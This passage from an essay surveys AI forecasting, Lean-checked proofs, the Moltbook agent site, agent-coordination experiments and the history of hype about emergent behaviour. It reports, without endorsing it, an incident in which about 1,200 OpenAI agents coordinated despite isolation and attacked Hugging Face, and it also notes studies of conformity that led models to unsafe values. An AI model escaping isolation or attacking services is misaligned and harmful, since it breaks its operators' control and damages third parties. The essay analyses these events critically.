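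Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too pessimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and expert forecasters with strong records in geopolitics did worst. AI researchers did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

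Todd gives a reason that recalls the dispute over scoring. When scores are low, steady progress can mean repeated doubling, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who add two points at a time will then underestimate later scores. Todd also gave too little weight to the possibility that the faster progress since 2024 would continue.

Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, although formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

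Todd's review covers a short period, and the forecasts are not independent, because a single unexpected acceleration could make nearly all of them too low. Some other predictions were too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very fast progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they described, later revised to 75%. Todd and most other forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Still, anyone who discounted every bold forecast because of the history of hype would have done badly over these 18 months.

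### Proofs that a computer can check

Benchmarks can leak into training data, but open mathematical problems avoid this because there is no answer to copy. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important ones by October 2026. A fluent answer can also fool its reader, but if someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check it.

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, earlier results or stated definitions. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but they don't have to judge whether the argument sounds intelligent. A count of solved problems doesn't show how many others the models tried and failed to solve, so it is better evidence of what they can do than of how reliably they do it.

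All-or-nothing scoring is also the right standard for proofs, because a proof with one false step may prove nothing. If a model got each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would complete a 200-step proof correctly on about 13% of attempts. At 99.9%, it would succeed on about 82%. That improvement would be barely visible on a chart of accuracy per step, but it could mean that most of the model's proofs are sound instead of broken.

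## Societies of AI agents, 2023 to 2026

People have also watched groups of language models for abilities or behaviour that no single model shows. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University put 25 agents, each with an invented personality, in a simulated town, where they made plans, chatted and passed on news. When the researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, others spread the invitation and some turned up. The behaviour was believable, but it took place in a closed world whose characters the researchers had written.

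Later groups were far larger. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists one with about 1,000 agents, another with about 65,000, and then Moltbook, with about 2.6 million registered agents.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site like Reddit, except that only AI agents were supposed to post. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model a lasting identity and a schedule. An agent's owner describes its personality in a file. At intervals of at least four hours, the software has the agent read the site and decide whether to post or comment.

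More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. In their posts, some agents discussed whether they were conscious. Others declared humanity obsolete, called for a secret language, or founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk described the activity as "the very early stages of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control. Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, called the activity "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

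Doubts about who was posting arose within days. The security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone and that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents then registered. The news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. Kahn (2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*) reports that a researcher traced two of the three most viral screenshots about private communication to people marketing AI messaging apps, and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

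Kahn compares the episode with a 2017 experiment in which Facebook researchers trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. Training rewarded the bots for successful bargaining but not for keeping to English, so they drifted into a shorthand. The researchers changed the set-up because they wanted bots that could bargain with people, but newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down for inventing a language. Moltbook's agents, by contrast, used already trained models whose weights did not change as they posted. A request for a private channel was therefore more likely to be an imitation of science fiction, or of ordinary Reddit users, than a strategy the agents had learned.

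### A test based on timing

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' scheduled activity from their owners' interventions, using 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. An agent left to its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person may tell an agent to post at any moment. Li measured how uneven the intervals were with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.3.

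Li classed agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those that scored above 1 as human-influenced. Only 9,838 agents had posted the five times needed for a score. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li then looked for the first post on each of six widespread topics and compared how common each topic was before and after a shutdown of the site.

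| Topic | Timing of the first poster | Fall in the topic's share of posts after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

No topic began with a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concluded that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven. But Li could use timing to classify the first poster for only four of the six topics. Since about 15% of classifiable agents looked autonomous, a random four would include none about half the time. The declines in these topics are also hard to interpret because every topic became less common, including talk of "my human", which Moltbook's own instructions to agents had encouraged. Some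 of the decline may be novelty wearing off.

Li used the shutdown as the main check on the timing measure. The security breach forced Moltbook offline on 31 January, and the site reset every agent's login. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that human-run agents came back first because their owners were paying attention, while the owners of scheduled agents had not yet noticed the problem.

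Elsewhere the paper reports that the share of autonomous agents rose from 9.2% around the time of the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to scheduled agents needing no reset and coming back before the human operators. The two explanations cannot both be right. The shutdown could also have distorted the measure itself. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, producing 20 four-hour gaps, and the shutdown adds one 44-hour gap. If the calculation includes the longer gap, the coefficient is about 1.4, and a perfectly regular agent counts as human-influenced.

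Li's other signals did not support the timing classes either. Timing was unrelated to promotional language and other signs of human prompting in the posts, and to the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts. Li argues that each signal captures a different kind of human involvement. Li may be right, but the other signals still don't corroborate the timing measure, and Li had no posts of known origin to test it against. A regular schedule is also weak evidence of where ideas come from, since an owner can write a prophet's personality into the agent's file and then leave the agent alone for a week.

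The general conclusion that people were heavily involved is more reliable than the percentages because other evidence supports it. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that activity peaked during North American and European business hours. Li also found that four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments in the first part of the study, nearly all on a single day. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script.

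### Few signs of socialisation

Even if people started the famous topics, the agents might still have influenced one another afterwards. Li, Li and Zhou looked for socialisation on Moltbook, which they define as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction within an AI-only society. The average content of posts stabilised quickly, but individual posts stayed diverse and did not converge. Agents hardly adjusted to feedback or to the agents they exchanged comments with. No agent kept a leading position for long, and agents often invented the influential figures they referred to.

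Li and colleagues conclude that large numbers and frequent contact are not enough to produce socialisation. This is useful evidence against the idea that a society will form by itself once there are enough agents, but it covers only the site's first weeks. They also assumed that no people took part in the exchanges, which the other evidence contradicts. An agent whose owner dictates its posts would show no influence from its neighbours, even if agents left alone could influence one another. Brach and colleagues also cite a conflicting study, in which agents shifted towards the kinds of post that attracted votes.

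Brach and his co-authors also tested whether Moltbook's text would harm a future model trained on it. When they trained an existing model on the posts, its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training the same model on an equal amount of human-written text from Reddit lowered its score almost as much, to 21.4%. Without this comparison, they could easily have blamed the drop on the text having been written by agents.

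### Agreement among 1,000 agents

Controlled experiments avoid the question of who is posting. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (Science Advances, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested whether agents would agree on a choice that did not matter. Half the agents began with one meaningless label and half with the other. The program then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the other agents' current labels, and prompted it to choose which one to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

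An earlier version of the paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), gives the results for groups of 50. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For nearly all the models, one formula described the choices well:

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(β × m) + 1]

- P(m) is the probability that an agent chooses the first label.
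- m is the lead of the first label, as a share of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports the first label, 0 if the group is evenly split, and −1 if everyone supports the second.
- β is what the researchers call the majority force.
- tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

If 30 agents out of 50 support the first label and 20 the second, m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 0 ignores the others and chooses the first label half the time. An agent with a β of 1 chooses it 60% of the time, and one with a β of 3 chooses it 77% of the time.

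Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to point the way most others do and heat disturbs this alignment. A high β corresponds to a low temperature. The same mathematics can therefore be used to predict the group's behavior. If β is below 1, support stays close to an even split. Above 1, a majority forms, but the group reaches full agreement quickly only if β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

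For most models β fell as the group grew, so each had a group size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. They compared these limits with the roughly 200 relationships people are thought to be able to maintain, and called the best models' coordination superhuman.

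The formula summarizes well how these models respond to a list of other agents' choices, and it makes testable predictions. Those predictions failed for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against a small majority, and for the labels "yes" and "no", because models preferred "yes" too strongly. The timing results for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents came from a single run.

Agreement of this kind is poor evidence of intelligence. A program of a few lines that always copied the majority would have an infinite β and would agree in groups of any size. The task was also much easier than the majority problem for cellular automata, where each cell sees only its neighbours and only one answer is right, because every agent saw the whole group and either answer was acceptable. The comparison with human friendships is also weak, because the agents knew each other only as names on a list with a letter beside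 each. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, quotes De Marzo's more modest reading, that "a basic ingredient is in place" but that the results do not show agents working together on complex tasks.

The research group NERDS (2026) describes a second experiment, in which the program paired agents at random and rewarded them if they picked the same word. Each agent saw only its own recent rounds and did not know that it belonged to a group. Populations still settled on a shared word. Sometimes the group reliably favoured one word even though every agent was neutral when tested alone, and sometimes it settled on the word its members had disfavoured. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

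This is stronger evidence of a group effect because the researchers compared the group's choice with its members' individual choices. A developer who tests agents one at a time could therefore miss a preference that appears only when many of them interact. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports two follow-up studies suggesting that conformity can also lead models to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values.

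Agents have also worked together on longer and more useful projects. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas. Before publishing, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory openly corrected something they had claimed, although nobody had required it. The models could have learned this habit from scientific writing, so the project is stronger evidence that such norms carry over into a group of agents than that a group can invent them.

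### The dispute over "civilizations"

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another coordinated without being instructed to. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated and reported on the incident. The main public argument was about what to call the behaviour, whereas people had argued over Moltbook about whether agents were behind the behaviour there at all.

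This hype cycle began with *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (2026), a widely shared account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He wrote that "3 consecutive secret AI civilizations got started, then got wiped out", and described his agents as giddy with excitement, desperately wanting things, and dying.

Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called this "dangerously misleading". Marcus reprints the core of his argument and agrees with it in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026). Seth accepted that the agents had done unexpected and bad things, but insisted that they are software and so do not experience time, want anything or die. He argued that the language draws attention away from the poor safeguards that allowed the attack, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls to give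 AI systems rights.

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) took the opposite view on the second reason, arguing that treating agents as broadly human-like predicts their behaviour better than treating them as ordinary programs. People say that a chess program is trying to protect its king because this explains a move better than a list of multiplications would, and nobody takes it as a claim about the program's feelings. He also pointed out that if overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, nobody would need to deny that the interns were human to hold OpenAI responsible.

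Goedecke is right that describing agents as human-like need not excuse the company, though Seth was worried about where readers direct their attention, and vivid stories may well affect that. Seth's comparison of agents to water running down a slope does little to help predict what they will do next, because nobody wrote code telling them to cooperate. But Goedecke's evidence is weaker than he suggests. He counts both agents that helped the group and agents that refused as successes for the human-like view. People do both, so supporters of that view need to say in advance which agents will help and which will refuse before they can claim to have predicted either.

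His defence also covers only some of Patel's words. "Wanted" can be shorthand for a pattern of behaviour, but "giddy" describes a feeling, and "civilization" makes a claim about a whole group and how long it lasts. Investigators can check whether one group of agents used anything left by an earlier group. Even if one did, a few months of activity by computer programs would fall far short of a civilization by most definitions.

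Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, found opposing views within a single company, Google DeepMind. Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to drop loaded terms such as "self-sacrificing", while Henry Shevlin warned that thinking of these systems as mere tools makes them seem more passive and less capable than they are. The newsletter Contraptions describes the two extremes as an outbreak of machine civilization and an ordinary security failure. These descriptions are partly compatible, because weak security can explain why the agents had the opportunity without explaining why so many of them cooperated.

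The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, thought the argument about words was distracting people from the more important question of whether hundreds of agents together had done something that none of them would probably have managed alone. He pointed to termites a few millimetres long whose nests reach six or seven metres. Termites show that a group can far exceed its members, but a termite, like the robots in the early swarms, is much simpler than a frontier language model. To find out how much the group contributed, researchers would have to give a single agent the same total computing time in a sealed test and see how far it got.

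Cosma Shalizi, who had harshly reviewed Wolfram's book, and the political scientist Henry Farrell published *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* in The Economist in October 2026. They objected to Patel's comparison of the agents with Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great, and also rejected the view that language models only parrot what people have written. As Farrell (2026) summarises their alternative in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, AI resembles the Homeric songs that inspired Alexander, expanded to include a vast amount of practical knowledge and able to act out its own stories.

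This would explain why agents might behave like loyal soldiers without having a soldier's feelings, since the texts they learned from are full of loyal soldiers. Goedecke also expects models trained on human writing to act in human-like ways, so the two views are closer than the tone of the dispute suggests. They differ over whether to think of an agent as an individual intelligence. The attack on Hugging Face happened whichever description people prefer, but experiments might favour one over the other. On the storybook view, agents trained on different texts should cooperate differently, which researchers could test with small models.

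## Why observers took emergent behaviour for progress

People saw characters and motives in moving shapes before any of the machines in this history existed. Psychologists studied this habit in 1944, four years before Ashby finished his homeostat. It helps explain why so many observers thought they were watching the beginnings of a mind. Misleading names, weak inferences, surprise and the need for money also contributed.

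### Moving shapes and imaginary vehicles

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They showed it twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the actions of living beings, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story.

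The experimenters told a second group of 36 to treat the movements as the actions of people, so their answers show how far viewers agreed, not how readily they saw people without being told to. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. Half thought two men were fighting over a woman. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards and had to describe what kind of person each shape was. All but two again wrote about human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill.

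Heider and Simmel had arranged the movements as chases and a fight, so viewers who saw a fight were not misreading the film. Nobody asked them whether they believed the shapes were alive. The study shows how quickly people attribute motives to moving shapes, but not that people are fooled. Still, if cardboard triangles can seem jealous, it is easy to see how Walter could think of self-recognition when he watched a tortoise flicker and jig at a mirror.

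In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined machines even simpler than Walter's. One is a cart with a light sensor and a motor on each side. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, a lamp to the left makes the left wheel turn faster, so the cart veers right and then slows down in the dark. Braitenberg called this fear. If the wires cross, the cart turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it approaches, which he called aggression.

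Anyone who knows the wiring can work out in a minute or so what the cart will do. Someone who sees only the cart has to infer the wiring from its movements, which many different mechanisms could produce. Braitenberg called this difference the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. He also wrote, "When we analyze a mechanism we tend to over estimate its complexity," a sentence quoted in Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015).

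Braitenberg's vehicles were thought experiments, so he did not measure how often people make this mistake. The opposite mistake is also common. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) argues that AI researchers have repeatedly underestimated what it takes to see, walk or hold a conversation, because people do these things without noticing the effort. Behaviour alone is therefore a poor guide to how complex the underlying mechanism is. Someone who has learned how simple Braitenberg's vehicles are may be too quick to assume that a language model also works by a simple mechanism.

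### Names that assume the answer

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), McDermott, a computer scientist, complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott thought this misled the researcher most of all. He recommended calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it performed some part of understanding.

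McDermott's renaming test works well on systems he never saw. If the "alpha wolf" in the grey wolf optimiser is renamed "the best candidate so far", nothing interesting remains that older methods lacked. A "parasite" in Tierra is still remarkable when described as "a 45-instruction program that runs its neighbour's copying routine", because nobody wrote that program.

Mitchell extends the complaint to the names of tests. Researchers called one benchmark a reading comprehension dataset and another a test of general language understanding. When programs beat the human scores on such tests, the press reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The programs had done well on one narrow set of questions, sometimes by using statistical shortcuts. Language models have since become far better at reading, but those scores were weak evidence that they would.

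In *Narratives of Artificial Life*, a study of how people told the story of Tierra, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles points out that the program's actual output was a set of bar graphs showing how many programs of each length existed over time. A promotional video from the Santa Fe Institute showed these programs as creatures resembling stylised ants, which multiplied in a landscape until a death's head, representing the reaper, appeared. Viewers naturally think of an ant as acting for its own purposes, so the video encourages them to think of a running program the same way. Ray had designed the system by analogy with living things and used names that explained what he was trying to do, so Hayles does not accuse him of simply adding the biology afterwards.

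Hayles also draws on the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich, who spent several months among the researchers at Santa Fe and interviewed Langton, Ray and Holland, among others. Many of them called their simulations "worlds" or "universes", meaning closed systems in which simple laws support more complicated events. The word matters because people explore a world to see what is in it, instead of checking it for errors as they would a program. Some of the researchers knew how much depended on how they viewed the programs. One told an interviewer, "It's not the system, it's the observer," when asked about the claim that such programs are alive.

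The artist Simon Penny objected to the field's name, "artificial life". Software can move from one computer to another because engineers designed computers that way. Penny (1996), in *The Darwin Machine*, argues that the name makes it seem natural that an organism's form can be separated from its material in the same way, which is what Langton needed to show. This is a fair warning about the name, but it does not prove Langton wrong. Penny also repeats Helmreich's observation that Ray described himself as "omniscient" about the physics of the world he had created, much like the God of Jewish and Christian tradition. That description may well reveal something about Ray's imagination, but it has no bearing on whether parasites evolved.

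Researchers may have been less misled than McDermott feared. The anthropologist Lars Risan spent eight months in 1994 with the artificial life group at the University of Sussex, where Thompson later evolved his chip. In his 1997 account, *Artificial Life*, he describes researchers putting quotation marks around words such as a robot's "brain", sometimes drawing them in the air as they spoke. None of these studies compared people who heard the biological names with people who heard neutral ones, so they document the language but not its effect on beliefs.

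### Where the inferences fail

Horgan used the term "seductive syllogism" for inferring from complicated patterns on a computer that there are simple rules in nature and that computers can help scientists find them.

Rain makes streets wet, but a wet street does not show that it has rained, because somebody may have washed it. Likewise, a complicated pattern does not show that a short rule produced it, because its causes may also be complicated. The street plan of an old city is intricate because thousands of people made separate decisions over centuries.

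A resemblance can still be evidence, but it is usually weak. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 10% chance that a simple rule explains some pattern in nature. If a simple rule would produce such a pattern 90% of the time, and other causes would do so 80% of the time, seeing the pattern should raise the scientist's estimate only to about 11%. A detail that a simple rule would also produce 90% of the time, but other causes only 9% of the time, would raise it to about 53%. The mistake in Horgan's syllogism is to treat patterns that almost anything could produce as if they were such telling details. Its last step also fails, because many different rules can produce patterns that look alike.

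Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who helped found the Santa Fe Institute and sat on its board, called a related mistake the "reminiscence syndrome". Researchers would run a simulation, notice that it looked like something in biology or physics, and immediately treat it as a decent model of that thing. Usually, Cowan told Horgan, the program just had "some accidental features that make it look like something". The researchers were inferring a similar mechanism from a similar appearance. Reynolds's boids looked like a flock, but that resemblance could not show why real animals move together. Young locusts, for example, march partly to avoid being eaten.

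The physicist Per Bak was among the boldest users of such resemblances. In his model of a sandpile, adding sand causes avalanches, which become rarer as their size increases, following a curve called a power law. Bak noted that earthquakes, extinctions and stock market movements seemed to follow power laws too, and concluded that "there must be a theory here". Horgan replied that many unrelated things follow bell curves, including intelligence scores and the apparent brightness of galaxies, and few scientists would look for a common cause. Sidney Nagel and his colleagues at the University of Chicago experimented with real sand and found that their pile tended to alternate between standing still and collapsing in large avalanches. Bak answered that other experiments supported his model. This dispute was better than most in the field because other people could test Bak's model by measuring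 real sandpiles.

Another mistake is to assume that an early success is progress towards the final goal. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel accused optimists about AI of this "first step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the phrase well known. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) compares the optimists to someone who climbs a hill and expects to reach the sky by carrying on. His brother Stuart, an engineer, gave the example of the first monkey to climb a tree, which by this reasoning had made progress towards landing on the moon.

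Taking emergent behaviour for progress relies on the unstated assumption that the remaining steps will resemble those already taken. De Garis had no evidence for this in CAM-Brain. But some first steps lead to further progress, and a long series of measured steps can be good evidence about the next one.

Dreyfus argued that early success does not guarantee final success, and concluded that there was "no reason to think that we are making progress towards AI". That does not follow, because a field can make progress without being certain to reach its goal. He published this in 2012, about two years after deep learning began its rise, by Mitchell's dating. He had also claimed too much decades earlier, when he argued that a computer could not reasonably be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert (1968) mocked that argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert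 L. Dreyfus*, and robots have since played the game.

### What surprise measures

Bedau's definition of weak emergence does not depend on anyone being surprised, but a well-known alternative does. In 1999, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test modelled on Turing's test for machine intelligence. It has three conditions:

1. Design: a designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts.
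2. Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes what the whole system does, using different terms.
3. Surprise: the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer.

One example from Ronald and colleagues is Langton's ant, which moves over a grid of black and white cells. It paints a black cell white and turns left, and paints a white cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves it builds a "highway", a repeating strip that extends indefinitely in one direction. Ronald and colleagues knew the rules and were still surprised, so the ant passed their test. A robot that followed walls by combining two behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, failed because anyone who knew about both could easily deduce that the robot would follow walls.

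Ronald and colleagues judged that Reynolds's boids had clearly passed their test for emergence in 1987 but arguably no longer did twelve years later, because computer graphics had made the technique familiar. The program had not changed, so the test must partly measure the observer. They acknowledged this, writing that the verdict depends on how sophisticated the observer is.

Information theory makes the same point with numbers. The surprise of an event, in bits, is

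surprise = log₂(1 / p)

where p is the probability the observer had given it. If one observer thought an outcome had one chance in 1,024, and another thought it had one chance in two, the same event carries ten bits of surprise for the first and one bit for the second. A large surprise can therefore mean that the system is impressive or that the observer's model was poor. When ChatGPT surprised so many AI researchers in 2022, much of what they learned was that they had been expecting too little.

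Surprise is more useful if observers write down beforehand what they expect, which Ronald and colleagues suggested as a possible addition to the test. Without such a record, people can easily misremember how likely they thought an outcome was, and enthusiasts and sceptics can both say afterwards that events confirmed their views.

In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) imagined an engineer who evolves a cleaning robot that picks up 72% of the rubbish on an office floor. The customer is happy, but the engineer cannot fully explain why the robot works or predict what it would do in another building. Ronald and Sipper argued that a company should test such a product much more strictly than one built on well-understood theory. They treated surprise as a warning about the limits of the engineer's knowledge, whereas many observers of emergent behaviour had treated it as a sign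 of technological progress.

### Promises, money and attention

Researchers also had practical reasons to sound confident. Mitchell describes a recurring cycle in AI. After an apparent breakthrough, researchers predict rapid success, and governments and companies pay for more work. When progress stalls, the money and jobs disappear. McDermott warned about this in 1984, when the field was booming. He imagined that in five years funding would collapse, start-ups would fail, and everyone would hurriedly rename their research projects. The collapse came at about that time. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her not to use the words "artificial intelligence" in job applications.

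The promise of a unified theory of complexity helped hold the Santa Fe Institute together. The institute was famous in 1995, though it supported only six full-time researchers on site and another 50 elsewhere. Holland, whom Horgan considered one of its more modest figures, had told an audience that trade balances, AIDS, mental health and computer viruses all centred on complex adaptive systems, and that general principles governed all such systems. His former student Mitchell told Horgan she did not even know what a unified theory would mean. Horgan observed that without the goal of a unified theory, the institute would become one more place where scientists used computers to work on their own subjects.

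Even the word "complexity" had financial value. The physicist Seth Lloyd had listed at least 31 definitions of it. According to Horgan, researchers had debated several times whether to drop the word, but kept it each time because it was so good for public relations. Horgan doubted that any government agency would pay for a "unified theory of interesting things".

Hayles describes a subtler incentive for calling an artificial life program alive. If the program is only a simulation, a biologist can ask whether its results are accidents of the program, and the researcher has to show that the same mechanism operates in nature. If the program is itself alive, it is worth studying for its own sake, and the researcher no longer has to show this. Calling Tierra alive therefore let researchers avoid the most awkward question about it. Ray and Langton may still have been sincere, even though the belief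 was convenient.

Incentives are weak evidence about whether a claim is true, since researchers with a good idea need money too. Critics also have incentives. Horgan was a journalist, debunking makes a good story, and Scientific American had earlier given the institute favourable coverage. Some of the harshest comments in his article came from the institute's board. Cowan complained of "tremendous hype", and Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in physics, did not think there was a theory of everything. The institute evidently tolerated dissent, even though the claims in its publicity were much more confident than those of some members.

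### The case for a reasonable bet

A rival explanation is that the enthusiasts were making sensible bets. Even McDermott, in the article that mocked his colleagues' programs, wrote that exploring weird ideas "is the only way to make progress". Suppose a sponsor supports 20 unlikely projects, each with a 5% chance of success, and a success is worth a hundred times the cost of one project. On average one project succeeds and repays the total cost five times over. But there is about a 36% chance that all 20 fail, and a historian would then find 20 disappointments even though every decision had been reasonable.

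This justifies trying something, but not promising that it will work. A researcher with a 5% chance of success should not tell the sponsor to expect a result by a certain date. People making a serious bet also want to know whether they have lost, so one can judge their seriousness by whether they ran the easy tests available and changed their minds afterwards.

Tierra fits the rival explanation very well, because Ray's first run needed few resources and produced a result quickly. He also set a criterion for the network version in advance. Holland, too, acted like someone making a bet when he helped test his own theory on the Royal Road functions and published the unfavourable result.

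Walter's remarks about the mirror are much harder to defend as a bet, because he could easily have run a test with a second lamp. The excitement in Moltbook's first days looks similar, since it came before anyone had established how many of the posts came from people. Perception and language explain both cases better than any calculation of odds.

CAM-Brain partly fits both accounts. In 1993 nobody knew whether evolved modules could be combined into something useful, so it was reasonable to pay a small team to find out. But de Garis's confident forecasts came from the first-step fallacy.

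A more general weakness of the psychological explanations is that they apply just as well when the excitement turns out to be right. Early users of language models also gave human names to what they saw, were surprised by it, and often worked for companies that needed investment. Knowing why people believe something does not settle whether it is true. In her 2021 essay, for example, Mitchell expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue, and described games such as charades as far beyond anything AI could do. No winter has come since, and AI can now do much that she thought was remote.

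Mitchell gave three examples of machines that people had wrongly hailed as first steps towards general intelligence: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, and GPT-3. Today's language models descend directly from GPT-3 but owe little to the methods behind Deep Blue or Watson. In 2021 the enthusiasm about all three sounded much the same, but GPT-3 differed in that researchers had measured steady improvement as such models grew.
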